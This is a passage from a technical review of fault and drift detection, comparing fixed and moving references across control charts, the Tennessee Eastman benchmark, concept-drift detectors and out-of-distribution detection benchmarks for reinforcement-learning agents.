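All of these charts compare new data with a fixed reference. A moving reference adds further delay because it absorbs part of the ramp. The charts also rely on a time between false alarms that engineers usually calculate by assuming that readings are independent. Liang and colleagues warn that with dependent data, a long average time to a false alarm does not guarantee a low probability of one. They suggest instead limiting the highest probability of a false alarm in any stretch of m steps, given that none has occurred before it. For an agent that works in episodes, m could be the length of an episode.

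## Machine faults and data streams, 1980s to 2010s: how a moving reference hides slow change

A control chart's single nominal mean works for the diameter of a machined part, but a chemical reactor or a robot has dozens of readings that vary constantly in normal operation. In the early 1970s, control engineers therefore began replacing the nominal mean with a mathematical model of the machine. They monitored the difference between the model's predictions and the measurements, as the simple robot detector does, and called it the residual.

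### Abrupt, incipient and intermittent faults

In *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, the control engineer Rolf Isermann sorts faults by how they develop over time. An abrupt fault is a step change, an incipient fault grows slowly, and an intermittent fault comes and goes. Engineers usually call a fault abrupt if it develops much faster than the machine's normal dynamics. A valve that takes a minute to jam is abrupt in a reactor that needs hours to settle, but gradual for a robot arm, where the same minute is 6,000 steps.

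Isermann also separates additive from multiplicative faults. An additive fault, such as a sensor offset, adds a fixed amount to a reading. A multiplicative fault changes a parameter that multiplies another variable, so it has no effect while that variable is zero. Friction, for example, multiplies a joint's speed. If a joint's friction doubles permanently, the residual is still normal while the joint is at rest. The anomaly score therefore rises and falls with the arm's movements, even though the injected fault is a step change.

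*Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, from IFAC, the international federation of control engineers, defines fault detection as finding out which faults are present and when. Fault identification is a separate, later task that determines a fault's size and how it varies over time. The same document reserves "perturbation" for an input that causes a temporary departure from the current state, a narrower meaning than in tests of agents. Another review, *Model-based fault-detection and diagnosis*, calls for early detection of small faults, whether abrupt or incipient, and for detection in machines whose controllers are running.

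### One slow drift among twenty faults

The best-known test of such methods is a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, which Downs and Vogel of the Eastman Company published in 1993. It has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper. The methods receive 41 measurements and 11 valve or flow settings, usually every three minutes. In the standard test recordings, the plant runs normally for 8 hours and then with one fault for 40 hours, or 800 samples.

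The plant has twenty standard faults. Seven are step changes, five are random variations in a feed or cooling-water property, two are sticking valves, and five are of undisclosed type. Only fault 13, a change in the reaction kinetics, is a slow drift.

Two studies give results for each fault. *Fault Detection and Identification using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) trains a network to predict the next sample and raises an alarm when the measurement is improbable, with the threshold set for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. *Dynamic Latent Variable Modelling and Fault Detection of Tennessee Eastman Challenge Process* (Samuel and Cao, 2016) reports detection delays, counting a fault as detected only after three consecutive samples over the threshold. One of its detectors uses canonical variate analysis, which finds the combinations of past readings that best predict future ones.

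| Type of fault | Fault numbers | Faulty samples with an alarm (Bayesian network) | Detection delay (canonical variate analysis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step change | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 99–100% | 6–12 minutes |
| Random variation | 8, 10, 11, 12 | 75–100% | 15–87 minutes |
| Slow drift | 13 | 96% | 96 minutes |
| Sticking valve | 14 | 100% | 6 minutes |
| Hard to observe | 3 (step), 9 (random), 15 (sticking) | 5–7% | 12–39 minutes |

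Canonical variate analysis detects fault 13, a slow drift, in 96 per cent of samples, but its detection delay for this fault is the longest of all twenty. It misses 32 of the 800 samples, which at three minutes each is 96 minutes, exactly the detection delay. Every miss therefore came before the first detection, and the rate is high only because the test ran for 40 hours. If the test had stopped after four hours, the same detector with the same delay would have scored 60 per cent.

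The benchmark can't show how much of the 96 minutes is due to the schedule, because it has no version of fault 13 in which the kinetics change suddenly. The faults also differ in size and in the part of the plant they affect.

Faults 3, 9 and 15 are hard to detect because they barely affect the readings. *Hierarchical Deep Recurrent Neural Network based Method for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2020) calls them "incipient", but they are a step change, a random variation and a sticking valve, respectively. *Deep Compression of Neural Networks for Fault Detection* (2021) leaves them out, as many studies do, on the grounds that they produce no observable change in the mean or variance. Readers who take "incipient" to mean slow to develop would wrongly conclude that detectors fail on the plant's slow faults.

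Researchers also disagree on whether a detector should catch these three faults. In the Bayesian network study, the faults count as controllable because the plant's controllers cancel the disturbance, and an alarm would only teach operators to distrust the monitor. By that standard, the network's alarm rate of 5 per cent of samples on fault 3 is ideal, and a principal component detector (which models the main ways the readings vary together) is oversensitive at 20 per cent. Samuel and Cao treat the same fault as something to detect, and count their method's 65 per cent alarm rate as a strength.

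The controllers also make one of the step changes look like a temporary disturbance. In fault 5, the condenser's cooling-water temperature jumps and about 32 variables oscillate. After about ten hours, all the measurements are back at their set points, and only the cooling-water flow remains abnormal. Samuel and Cao's version of principal component analysis raises the alarm within six minutes but flags only 22 per cent of the samples over the whole 40 hours. An operator could easily mistake the end of the alarm for the end of the fault.

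### What data-stream researchers mean by gradual

From the 2000s, machine learning researchers worked on a related problem, which they call concept drift. A program that sorts incoming items, such as emails into spam and not spam, gets worse when the items change. In 2014 João Gama and colleagues published the survey that most later work follows. It distinguishes sudden, incremental, gradual and recurring drift.

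Their incremental drift passes through many intermediate states, as a ramp does. In their gradual drift, old and new conditions alternate, and the new ones become more frequent until they take over. *A Data Generator to Explore the Interaction Between Anomalies and Concept Drift* (Park, Nehete and colleagues, 2024) generates gradual drift by drawing each data point in the transition from either the old stream or the new one. The chance of drawing from the new stream follows an S-shaped curve.

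A blend can be detected sooner than a ramp because it contains full-size changes from early on. When the robot joint's friction doubles along a 1,000-step ramp, the first alarm typically comes after about 160 steps. In a blend over the same 1,000 steps, the chance that a step has doubled friction rises steadily from 0 to 1. Even the first steps with doubled friction score about 4, above the threshold of 3, so the first alarm comes after about 40 steps on average. A detector that does well on "gradual drift" in the data-stream sense may therefore do much worse on wear.

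### DDM, EDDM and ADWIN

Gama and three colleagues published the Drift Detection Method (DDM) in 2004. It monitors a classifier that learns its correct answers shortly after it makes its predictions. After i examples, DDM calculates the share of errors so far, p_i, and its standard deviation

s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i).

DDM stores the values of p and s at the point where their sum was lowest, as p_min and s_min. When p_i + s_i reaches p_min + 2s_min, DDM issues a warning and starts to save examples. When the sum reaches p_min + 3s_min, DDM declares a drift, replaces the classifier with one trained on the saved examples, and restarts its counts. The stored minimum is in effect a fixed reference until an alarm resets it, but p_i responds slowly to change because it averages over every example since the last reset.

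Two years later, Baena-García and colleagues proposed the Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM), aimed at gradual drift. It tracks the distance between errors, measured in examples, which shrinks as errors become more frequent. EDDM adds twice the standard deviation of this distance to its mean and divides the sum by the highest value the sum has reached. It signals a warning when the ratio falls below 0.95 and drift when it falls below 0.90.

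A noise-free calculation shows how the two differ. Suppose a classifier's error rate doubles from 10 to 20 per cent, either at once or along a ramp over 10,000 examples. The table gives the delay in examples.

| Examples before the onset | Change | DDM | EDDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Sudden | 240 | 190 |
| 1,000 | Ramp | 4,850 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | Sudden | 640 | 1,870 |
| 10,000 | Ramp | 4,300 | 6,500 |

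After a short healthy period, EDDM detects the ramp much faster than DDM, as its designers intended. After a long one, it is slower than DDM on both changes, because the 10,000 healthy examples dilute the new errors and EDDM always requires a 10 per cent fall in its ratio. DDM partly makes up for the dilution because its margin above its minimum narrows as examples accumulate. DDM takes longer to detect the ramp after the short healthy period than after the long one, because its minimum has not settled by the onset. The minimum keeps falling for several hundred examples while the error rate is already rising, so the reference includes the start of the fault.

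EDDM's fixed percentage threshold causes false alarms. After 100 errors at a constant error rate of 10 per cent, chance alone moves its statistic by about 12 per cent in a typical run, which is more than the 10 per cent fall that counts as a drift.

Bifet and Gavaldà's adaptive windowing method, ADWIN (2007), keeps a window of recent values between 0 and 1, such as errors coded as 1 and correct answers as 0. After each new value it considers the ways of cutting the window into an older and a newer part, with n₀ and n₁ values. If the two averages differ by more than

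ε = √(ln(4n/δ) / (2m)), where n = n₀ + n₁ and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁,

it drops the oldest values and reports a change. The user chooses δ, which limits the chance of a false cut at each step. The window grows while nothing changes and shrinks when something does.

On a ramp that rises by r per step, the averages of the two halves of a window of n values differ by rn/2. With δ = 0.002 and r = 0.0001, the window has to reach about 2,300 values before this difference exceeds ε, and by then the mean has risen by 0.23 across the window. A ramp ten times slower needs about 11,000 values and rises by only 0.11. ADWIN therefore detects even a very slow ramp if it lasts long enough, because the window keeps growing until the difference exceeds ε. If memory limits the window to 1,000 values, the two halves never differ by more than 500r, while ε is 0.17, so apart from chance alarms ADWIN misses every ramp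 slower than 0.00034 per step.

### A reference that follows the fault

The same limit applies to any detector that compares the present with a reference that trails it by a constant number of steps, L. Suppose the score has mean 0 until the onset t* and then rises by r per step. Once L steps have passed, the reference is also on the ramp, and the gap between present and reference is

r(t − t*) − r(t − L − t*) = rL.

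The time t cancels out, so the gap stops growing. A detector with an alarm threshold of c therefore misses every ramp slower than c/L, no matter how far the ramp goes.

For the robot joint, doubling friction over 1,000 steps raises the mean score by 0.004 per step. If the detector's reference is the mean score 100 steps earlier, the gap levels off at 0.4, far below the threshold of 3. Friction would have to double within about 133 steps for the gap to reach 3. With a fixed reference, the gap reaches 3 at step 750. If friction kept rising at the same rate, it would be ten times its nominal value after 9,000 steps, and the gap to the moving reference would still be 0.4.

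Noise will eventually trigger an alarm, but an operator cannot tell it from a false one. With a gap of 0.4, a single step passes the threshold about once in 215 steps, compared with once in 740 when nothing is wrong.

Many detectors update the reference by mixing in a small share λ of each new reading. On a ramp, the reference trails by about 1/λ steps, so λ = 0.01 gives the same gap of 0.4. A larger λ, which designers often choose to reduce false alarms, shrinks the gap and makes the detector miss more slow changes.

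Averaging helps. If a detector compares the mean of the latest w readings with the mean of the w readings before them, the gap is rw and its standard deviation is √(2/w). The ratio of the two is

r · w^(3/2) / √2.

At r = 0.004 this reaches 3 when w is about 104, and a ramp ten times slower needs a w of about 480. Every window length still has a rate below which the detector fails, but that rate falls quickly as the window gets longer.

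When a machine wears over weeks, the threshold depends on daily changes in temperature and workload rather than on sampling noise, which nearly disappears in a daily average taken at a hundred steps per second. Suppose friction doubles over 30 days, raising the mean score by 0.13 a day, and the detector compares each day's average with the previous day's. If the harmless differences between days have a standard deviation of 0.2, a threshold of three standard deviations is 0.6, and a daily gap of 0.13 never reaches it. If the detector instead compares each day's average with the average from before the wear began, the gap passes 0.6 on the fifth day.

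A sudden change, by contrast, produces a large but brief gap from a moving reference. If the change has size d, the gap is d for L time steps and then returns to zero, because the reference now consists of faulty data. The detector can raise an alarm only during those L steps, and any alarm stops while the fault continues.

A similar effect may explain an odd result on the chemical plant. *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026) trains a network on fault-free data to reconstruct the last sample of a 50-sample window. The method first subtracts the window's mean, which acts as a moving reference. The network's AUROC is 0.92 for the slow drift but 0.52, 0.63 and 0.70 for the step faults 4, 5 and 7, although the Bayesian network flags every sample of these three. In these three faults, the controllers return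 the measurements to normal and only a valve or flow setting stays displaced. Subtracting the window's mean removes a constant displacement once the onset is more than 50 samples in the past. The slow drift presumably keeps the control loops moving, so the readings vary within each window. The two networks also differ in other ways, so the subtraction may not be the whole cause.

A reference can also move unintentionally, even when the detector's model is fixed. Suppose a detector predicts the next sensor reading as 0.99 times the current one, and the sensor develops a constant offset of one unit. The offset shifts both the current and the next reading by one unit, so the prediction shifts by 0.99 and the gap between prediction and reading changes by only 0.01. Friction is easier to detect this way, because it changes how one state leads to the next.

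### Sudden and gradual drift with two kinds of reference

*Evaluating Data Distribution Based Concept Drift Detectors* (Kanniainen, 2023), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, directly compares a fixed and a moving reference. Kanniainen tested detectors that use only the incoming data, because DDM and EDDM need the right answer for every example, which a deployed program often never receives. Each of the three artificial datasets has 100,000 rows and a drift that starts at row 55,000 and is either sudden or spread over 500 to 20,000 rows. The first 30,000 rows are the fixed reference, and the rest form seven batches of 10,000.

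One detector, a rank test, checks whether the values in one batch tend to be higher or lower than those in another. Kanniainen used it to compare each batch with the fixed reference in one version and with the previous batch in the other. On the easiest dataset, both versions detected every drift in the batch where it began. The table gives the results for the harder AGRAW2 dataset, with text categories converted into numbers by target encoding.

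| Width of the drift | Fixed reference | Previous batch as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden, or up to 5,000 rows | One batch late | Missed |
| 10,000 rows | One batch late | One batch late |
| 20,000 rows | Two batches late | Missed |

Comparison with the moving reference failed to detect even the sudden drift. The drift began at row 55,000, in the middle of the third batch, so only half of that batch had changed. The third batch therefore differed from the second by half of the full change, and the fourth differed from the third by the other half. Neither difference was significant, whereas the fourth batch differed from the fixed reference by the full amount. Kanniainen gives a similar explanation. If the drift had begun at the start of a batch, that batch would have differed from the moving reference by the full amount.

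The moving reference did better in some cases. It detected the 10,000-row drift in AGRAW2, and with another encoding it detected a drift of the same width in the third dataset two batches sooner than the fixed reference. Each result comes from a single dataset, so both may be due to chance.

Kanniainen concludes that the detectors did about as well on gradual drift as on sudden drift, apart from one that failed once the drift was 10,000 rows wide. But his batches are too large to support much of a comparison. Every drift up to 5,000 rows wide was complete before the fourth batch began, so a detector that needs a fully changed batch would score the same on all of them. His false-alarm rates are also weak evidence, because only two batches come before the drift, so the rate can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent.

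### Keeping a fixed reference as well

The obvious remedy is to keep both a fixed and a moving reference. A fixed reference recorded when the machine was healthy catches slow changes, because the gap between it and the current readings keeps growing. The moving reference still catches sudden changes after the machine has settled at a new and acceptable level. An alarm from the fixed reference alone suggests to the operator that the change was slow or happened a while ago.

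Two comparisons produce more false alarms than one, but correcting for this delays detection only slightly. With a threshold of 3 for each, the combined false-alarm rate roughly doubles. Raising both thresholds to 3.2 brings it back down, and the mean score on the 1,000-step ramp then passes the fixed reference's threshold at step 800 instead of 750.

The larger problem with a fixed reference is that it raises alarms on harmless changes. Ammar Khodja and colleagues want a separate model of normal behaviour for each operating condition because, with a single fixed reference, every legitimate change in the plant's operation looks like a fault. They have so far tested their network only under fixed conditions. Park and colleagues give the example of a heart monitor, where existing methods classify the rise in heart rate during exercise as an anomaly.

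Kanniainen's results on real weather records suggest how many false alarms a fixed reference can cause. He trained a classifier to predict rain and treated a drop in its accuracy as a sign of harmful drift. With about sixteen years of daily data as the fixed reference, the rank test flagged 87 per cent of the months in which accuracy had dropped and 84 per cent of those in which it had held up, so an alarm was almost no help in telling the two apart. A single month differs from a reference that covers all seasons even when the climate is stable. With yearly batches, which contain every season, the test raised fewer false alarms but was still not a useful detector. It flagged 61 per cent of the harmful batches and 53 per cent of the harmless ones.

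Temperature has the same effect on a robot, whose joints usually have more friction when they are cold. Suppose that over the year the mean score of a healthy joint swings between −2 and 2 with the weather. With a fixed reference and a threshold of 3, about one step in six raises an alarm on the coldest days. A threshold of 5 brings that back to one in 740. But in mild weather, friction then has to rise by 125 per cent, instead of 75 per cent, for the mean score to reach the threshold.

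One way to avoid this is to compare each week with the same week a year earlier, so that the seasons cancel out. This is still a moving reference, with L equal to one year. If friction takes two years to double, the gap levels off at 2, below the threshold of 3, and the detector misses the wear. If each week is instead compared with the same week of the machine's first year, the gap keeps growing and reaches 3 after a year and a half. That method needs a full year of data from a healthy machine, so it can't be used during the first year, when the machine may already be wearing.

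A monitor can better distinguish faults from harmless changes if it also measures what causes the harmless changes. If the robot's detector takes the joint's temperature as an input, it can predict the extra friction on a cold day and leave only the wear in the residual. Without that measurement, three months of cooling and three months of wear can produce the same rise in the score, and no choice of reference will separate them until the weather warms.

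Permanent changes are harder to handle. A new lubricant or a heavier product on the line shifts the score for good, and the alarm continues until somebody resets the fixed reference. Each reset makes any accumulated wear part of the new reference. Automatic resets after each alarm, as in DDM, do the same without anybody checking the machine. They also make it easier for adversaries to avoid detection by changing gradually. Park and colleagues note that fraudsters often shift their transaction patterns this way.

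## The first detection benchmarks for reinforcement learning, 2021 to 2024: sudden changes at random times

Most detectors for reinforcement-learning agents have a fixed reference, which in principle should help them detect gradual wear. But the first benchmarks for comparing these detectors, published between 2021 and 2024, consist almost entirely of sudden changes. The benchmarks differ mainly in when the change starts.

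### Altered from the first step

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) used three standard tasks in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In Cartpole the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, in Pendulum it swings a pole upright, and in Pong it plays the video game from images. They made 90 altered versions of Cartpole by multiplying or dividing one of five physical parameters, such as gravity or pole length, by a factor between 2 and 10. Pendulum has 40 altered versions, and Pong has 20 with noisy, blurred or coarse images.

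Each version keeps its altered value for the whole episode. The change is there before the first observation, so there is no onset and no detection delay to measure.

All three detectors estimate how uncertain the agent's network is about its actions. One is an ensemble, which trains several copies of the network from different random starting weights and uses their disagreement as the anomaly score. With the pole at four times its normal length, the ensemble's AUROC averaged 0.88 over five trials, and in an example episode its anomaly score exceeded the threshold from the first few steps. On Pendulum, the best average AUROC of any detector was 0.68.

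Comparing altered episodes with nominal ones has an advantage over the later benchmarks because both kinds of episode start at step 0, so a score that simply rises with time does not separate them. This advantage is incomplete in Cartpole, where an episode ends when the pole falls. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro tested detection only on versions in which the trained agent fails, so the altered episodes may be short and contain mostly early steps.

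### A switch at a random step

In Danesh and Fern's design, which most later work copied, a sudden change starts at a random step and lasts until the end of the run. Their seven tasks are three simple control problems (Cartpole, landing a spacecraft, and swinging up a two-link arm called Acrobot) and four simulated walking or running robots. For each task, they recorded 10,000 unperturbed runs for fitting detectors and 1,000 runs with each of eight perturbations.

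| Perturbation | What happens after the onset | Size over time |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Noise corrupts some sensor readings | Constant |
| Sensor shutdown | Some sensors read zero | Constant |
| Calibration failure | Some readings are multiplied by a constant, from 1.25 to 10 | Constant |
| Sensor drift | Noise on some sensors gets larger as the run goes on | Grows |
| Wind from the left, wind from the right | A simulated wind alters the agent's actions | Constant |
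| Gravity | Gravity changes by at most about 12 per cent | Constant |
| Body parts | Lengths, masses or engine power change | Constant |

Only sensor drift grows. The other seven perturbations are step changes.

Danesh and Fern left out changes that make the agent fall or crash soon after onset. Such failures are trivial to detect, and a detector is meant to raise the alarm before they happen. To avoid them, Danesh and Fern altered at most 20 per cent of the sensors in any run and used pilot tests to choose the physical changes. The changes they kept reduce the agent's reward without ending its run. The simulated two-legged runner HalfCheetah, for example, loses between 23 and 31 per cent of its reward.

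This filter also limits which faults the benchmark can include. If a joint seizes suddenly, the robot falls, so the fault has to be left out. If the same joint stiffens over a thousand steps, the robot may walk for hundreds of them before it falls, and a useful detector would raise the alarm in that time. A benchmark with gradual changes could therefore have included some of the most dangerous faults, which a benchmark of sudden changes has to exclude.

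Their main detector, a recurrent implicit quantile network (RIQN), predicts each sensor's next reading from the earlier ones. It keeps a memory of the run and returns a range of possible readings instead of a single one. Five such networks each draw eight samples, and the anomaly score is the average distance between the samples and the actual reading. A CUSUM then turns the scores into alarms.

With one-step predictions, RIQN's average delay was between 3 and 7 steps, depending on the task and the group of perturbations. But it also raised alarms on 7 to 17 per cent of nominal steps, which Danesh and Fern consider far too many for practical use. False alarms this frequent produce short delays by chance, so they may account for much of the apparent speed. The delays are also averaged over whole groups of perturbations, so they don't show how long RIQN took to detect the one growing fault.

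### How far ahead to predict

RIQN can also predict further ahead by feeding its own predictions back in as if they were readings. Danesh and Fern compared predictions 1, 10 and 20 steps ahead.

One-step prediction did clearly worse on sensor drift than on the other sensor faults, and longer horizons helped considerably with drift. For the other sensor faults, one-step prediction was best in the large majority of tasks, and longer horizons did much worse on sensor shutdown. For the physical changes, the horizon made little difference, though one-step prediction had a small advantage.

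The detector that predicts each reading as 0.99 times the previous one, and so barely notices a constant offset, also shows why a one-step prediction error stays small under slow drift. Suppose that the sensor's normal noise has a standard deviation of 1 and that its offset grows by r at every step. After 100 steps the offset is 100r, but the latest reading, on which the prediction is based, already contains 99r of it. The average prediction error is therefore

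100r − 0.99 · 99r ≈ 2r.

A prediction made 20 steps earlier is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, times the reading at that time, which contained an offset of only 80r. Its average error is

100r − 0.82 · 80r ≈ 35r.

The longer prediction is also less certain, because the noise from twenty steps adds up to a standard deviation of about 4.1. Divided by that standard deviation, its error is about 8.5r, roughly four times the one-step error of 2r.

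A sudden offset has the opposite effect. When the offset begins, the error equals the full offset at either horizon, but the one-step prediction has less noise, so its signal-to-noise ratio is four times as high.

A longer horizon effectively moves the detector's reference further back. A prediction made from far enough in the past would be the sensor's long-run mean, a fixed reference.

Unlike this example, RIQN has a memory and several sensors, so it could also notice that a drifting sensor disagrees with the others. Danesh and Fern do not specify whether the noise in their sensor drift is new at every step or accumulates. Longer horizons helped, which suggests that it accumulates, since new noise at every step is easiest to detect one step ahead.

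Averaged over all perturbations, the three horizons had similar AUROCs. The longer ones also increased the delay without reducing false alarms, so Danesh and Fern concluded that they had no advantage. They had expected the extra delay, arguing that a horizon of Δ steps makes the delay at least Δ. This does not follow from their definition of the score, because the prediction for the first faulty reading was made Δ steps earlier, from clean data, and the detector can compare the reading with that prediction as soon as the reading arrives. The extra delay may come from the larger uncertainty of long predictions.

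The conclusion that longer horizons do not help depends on the mix of perturbations. Seven of the eight are sudden, so any advantage on gradual changes has little effect on the average. With four of each, longer horizons would probably have looked much better.

Danesh and Fern show the AUROC for drift only in a chart, but it can be estimated from their tables. In three of the seven tasks, RIQN's average AUROC over the sensor faults is 1.00, so that average cannot include a clearly worse result on drift. If it leaves drift out, the reported averages over all eight perturbations imply an AUROC for drift between 0.61 and 0.79 in six of the tasks. For the seventh, a walking robot, the same calculation gives an impossible value above 1, so the tables may contain another error.

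### PEDM: judging one transition at a time

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) chose the shortest prediction horizon because learned models of an environment predict the next step well but become much less accurate further ahead. Their detector, the Probabilistic Ensemble Dynamics Model (PEDM), judges each transition from one state to the next separately.

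PEDM has five neural networks, each trained on a different random sample of the nominal data. Each network takes the current state and the agent's action and predicts a Gaussian distribution for each component of the next state. PEDM draws 200 possible next states from each network and measures the distance from each one to the actual next state. Haider and colleagues found that the smallest of these distances made the best anomaly score, because a single accurate prediction is enough to show that a transition is normal.

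The onset is still random. Each of the 100 episodes has a different starting state, and the perturbation begins at a random step and lasts until the end. On average, half of the steps are perturbed.

The perturbations are all step changes to four simulated tasks, including HalfCheetah and two robot arms, Reacher and Pusher. They change the body's mass, scale the agent's actions, shift the actions by a constant, add noise to them, or push on one part of the body with a constant force. The minor version of each changes the original values by 1 per cent, and the severe version by up to 100 per cent.

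PEDM's average AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.96 on the severe versions, the best or joint best result in every task. On the minor versions it was between 0.47 and 0.58, close to guessing. Haider and colleagues consider this acceptable because the minor changes reduced the agent's reward by at most 1 per cent, so an operator has little reason to want an alarm for them.

That argument works for a change that stays small. Wear that has so far altered a joint by 1 per cent may also leave the reward unchanged, but an early alarm would give the operator time to order a replacement. A detector cannot earn credit for such a warning in a benchmark where every perturbation has a constant size.

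Haider and colleagues also varied the force on the Reacher arm over a range. Every detector improved as the force grew, and PEDM detected it well even at forces that reduced the reward only a little. These results give a rough idea of how PEDM would respond to a ramp, because it has no memory and its score depends on the current force, not on how fast the force grew. If the force grew slowly, the alarm would come roughly when it reached a size that PEDM can detect at a sudden onset. Benchmarks published in 2026 have tested PEDM on ramps directly.

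This reasoning doesn't apply to sensors. When a force acts on the arm, PEDM's input (the current state) is still correct, and only the next state differs from the prediction. When a sensor drifts, the input drifts too, as in the example of the growing offset, and most of the error cancels. Haider and colleagues tested PEDM on the four sensor faults of Danesh and Fern, and it did worst on drift in every task except Acrobot.

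| Task | AUROC on sensor drift | Lowest AUROC on the other three sensor faults | Reward lost to drift, Haider and colleagues | Reward lost to drift, Danesh and Fern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 1.00 | 1.00 | None | 26% |
| Cartpole | 0.57 | 0.89 | 6% | 12% |
| Lunar lander | 0.74 | 0.87 | 13% | 39% |
| Ant | 0.87 | 0.99 | 4% | 34% |
| HalfCheetah | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1% | 29% |
| Hopper | 0.77 | 0.95 | 2% | 34% |
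| Walker | 0.63 | 0.93 | 1% | 24% |

Both teams set out to inject the same drift into the same tasks, but the last two columns show that it reduced the walking robots' reward by 24 to 34 per cent in Danesh and Fern's runs and by 1 to 4 per cent in those of Haider and colleagues. Each team trained its own agents, which may differ in robustness, but the teams may also have injected drifts of different sizes. Haider and colleagues report that they could not reproduce the earlier results.

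They take the small loss of reward as a sign that drift is only a minor perturbation. If so, PEDM's low scores on drift could be due to the drift's small size as much as its slow growth. Separating the two would require a sudden version of the drift, with the same noise at its final size from the onset, and neither team ran one.

### Noise of constant size that becomes correlated

Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, criticised these benchmarks for a different reason. Most of the noise in them is independent from one step to the next, whereas real faults tend to persist, as when a smudge on a robot's camera lens distorts every image in a similar way. Nasvytis and colleagues therefore designed tests in which the noise is present throughout and only its correlation over time changes.

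Before the onset, the noise at each step is new. After it, the noise follows

Y_t = φ Y_{t−1} + ε_t,

where ε_t is a new random amount and φ sets how much of the previous noise carries over. In their illustration φ is 0.95, so half of any excursion remains after about 13 steps and the noise wanders slowly. In a second version, each value depends on the one two steps before. They train each agent with the uncorrelated noise already present, so noise as such is part of its nominal conditions. The onset is a random step at least five steps from either end of the episode, and the correlation lasts until the end.

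Nasvytis and colleagues keep the size of the noise constant, so a detector has to recognise a change in the noise's structure and cannot rely on noise suddenly appearing. With φ = 0.95, they reduce the random part added at each step to about 31 per cent of its former size, because the noise would otherwise become about three times as large.

They add the noise to the agent's observations or to the state of the simulated world. In the simplest test, the world never changes and the agent receives only the noise. PEDM's AUROC in this test was 0.51 for one-step correlation and 0.50 for two-step correlation, no better than guessing.

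The reason is that PEDM learned from uncorrelated noise, for which the best prediction of the next value is always the mean, zero. Its score is then in effect the distance of each reading from zero. Correlated noise of the same size is no further from zero on average, so the score does not change. (If the noise had also tripled in size, such a score would have reached an AUROC of about 0.8.)

The readings contain plenty of evidence of the change, but a detector has to compare successive readings to use it. By the likelihood-ratio measure used for CUSUM, a switch to φ = 0.95 yields an average of −½ ln(1 − φ²) ≈ 1.16 units of evidence per step, about as much as a step change of 1.5 standard deviations.

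Nasvytis and colleagues' own detector, DEXTER (Detection via Extraction of Time Series Representations), takes the last ten values of each sensor and computes hundreds of statistics from them, such as the median, the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. An isolation forest then scores how unusual these statistics are by measuring how few random splits of the data separate them from the nominal examples. A version called DEXTER+C adds a CUSUM, and they gave PEDM the same CUSUM for comparison. They set both thresholds so that about one clean episode in a hundred would raise an alarm.

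| Test | AUROC, PEDM | AUROC, DEXTER | Detection time, PEDM with CUSUM | Detection time, DEXTER with CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only, one-step correlation | 0.51 | 0.89 | 200.0 | 19.8 |
| Noise only, two-step correlation | 0.50 | 0.83 | 200.0 | 28.0 |
| Cartpole with scaled actions, minor | 0.59 | 0.76 | 153.1 | 44.8 |
| Cartpole with scaled actions, severe | 0.94 | 0.64 | 1.7 | 50.4 |

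DEXTER also had the highest AUROC in 17 of the 18 tests with noise on the observations and in 11 of the 12 with noise on the state. But its AUROC was low, between 0.51 and 0.70, with noise on the state of the Reacher arm.

The correlated noise wanders slowly, but it starts suddenly, with the correlation φ jumping from zero to its full value in a single step. Nasvytis and colleagues could have raised φ gradually from 0 to 0.95 over a thousand steps, which would have made detection much harder. Halfway through this increase, at φ = 0.475, a step yields only a ninth of the evidence that it yields at φ = 0.95.

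### Small changes that last

The Cartpole rows of the table come from tests by Haider and colleagues. PEDM with CUSUM needs 1.7 steps to detect the change when the simulator scales the agent's actions by a large factor, and 153 steps when it changes them by 1 per cent.

PEDM's average of 153 steps comes mostly from undetected runs, which Nasvytis and colleagues count as 200 steps, the maximum length of an episode. This average means PEDM missed the change in more than half the runs, and in about three quarters if its alarms came quickly. The rule also penalises detectors for changes that begin near the end of an episode. A detector that always takes exactly 20 steps would average about 34, because about 8 per cent of changes begin with fewer than 20 steps left.

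Adding a CUSUM helps little with such a small change because the data contain too little evidence. If PEDM's scores were normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.59 would correspond to a shift of about a third of a standard deviation. With one false alarm per hundred 200-step episodes, the classical lower bound on detection delay is about 190 steps, but on average only 100 steps remain after a random onset.

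A fault that grows slowly starts small, so these results suggest that a one-step detector will miss its early stages. They are less informative about the later stages, because the minor change stays at 1 per cent, while a gradual fault keeps growing and produces more evidence per step.

DEXTER seems to do much better on the minor change, with an AUROC of 0.76 and a detection time of 45 steps. But its AUROC is higher for the minor change than for the severe one, which would be odd if it were responding to the fault. Its AUROC is also nearly the same, between 0.72 and 0.76, for all five minor changes in Cartpole.

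The way Nasvytis and colleagues report AUROC may explain this. They count an AUROC of 0.24 as 0.76, reasoning that unusually low scores could also be a sign of a change. In Cartpole, the cart and pole first move from their starting position to a stable one and then stay there. Haider and colleagues found that detectors that look for rare states give this opening phase a high anomaly score. Most runs are still nominal at that point, so the detectors' AUROC on the minor changes was well below 0.5. An isolation forest, the algorithm inside DEXTER, had an AUROC of 0.23, which Nasvytis and colleagues would report as 0.77.

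DEXTER's 0.76 may therefore reflect the opening phase of the episode more than the 1 per cent change. Its detection time of 45 steps is evidence against this, since a missed run counts as 200. But the paper's tables don't show how many false alarms the detectors raised in the test, so it's hard to know how much to rely on the detection time. DEXTER's 0.89 and 0.83 on the noise-only tests are much more convincing, because those tests have no opening phase.

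DEXTER+C also has an unusual CUSUM that subtracts only the average nominal score at each step, so its slack is zero. If the scores were independent with a standard deviation of 1, its threshold would have to be about 36 for episodes of 200 steps, while an ordinary CUSUM with a slack of 0.5 and a similar number of false alarms would have a threshold of about 8. DEXTER's scores are not independent, because its windows overlap. The table gives the noise-free delays of both CUSUMs.

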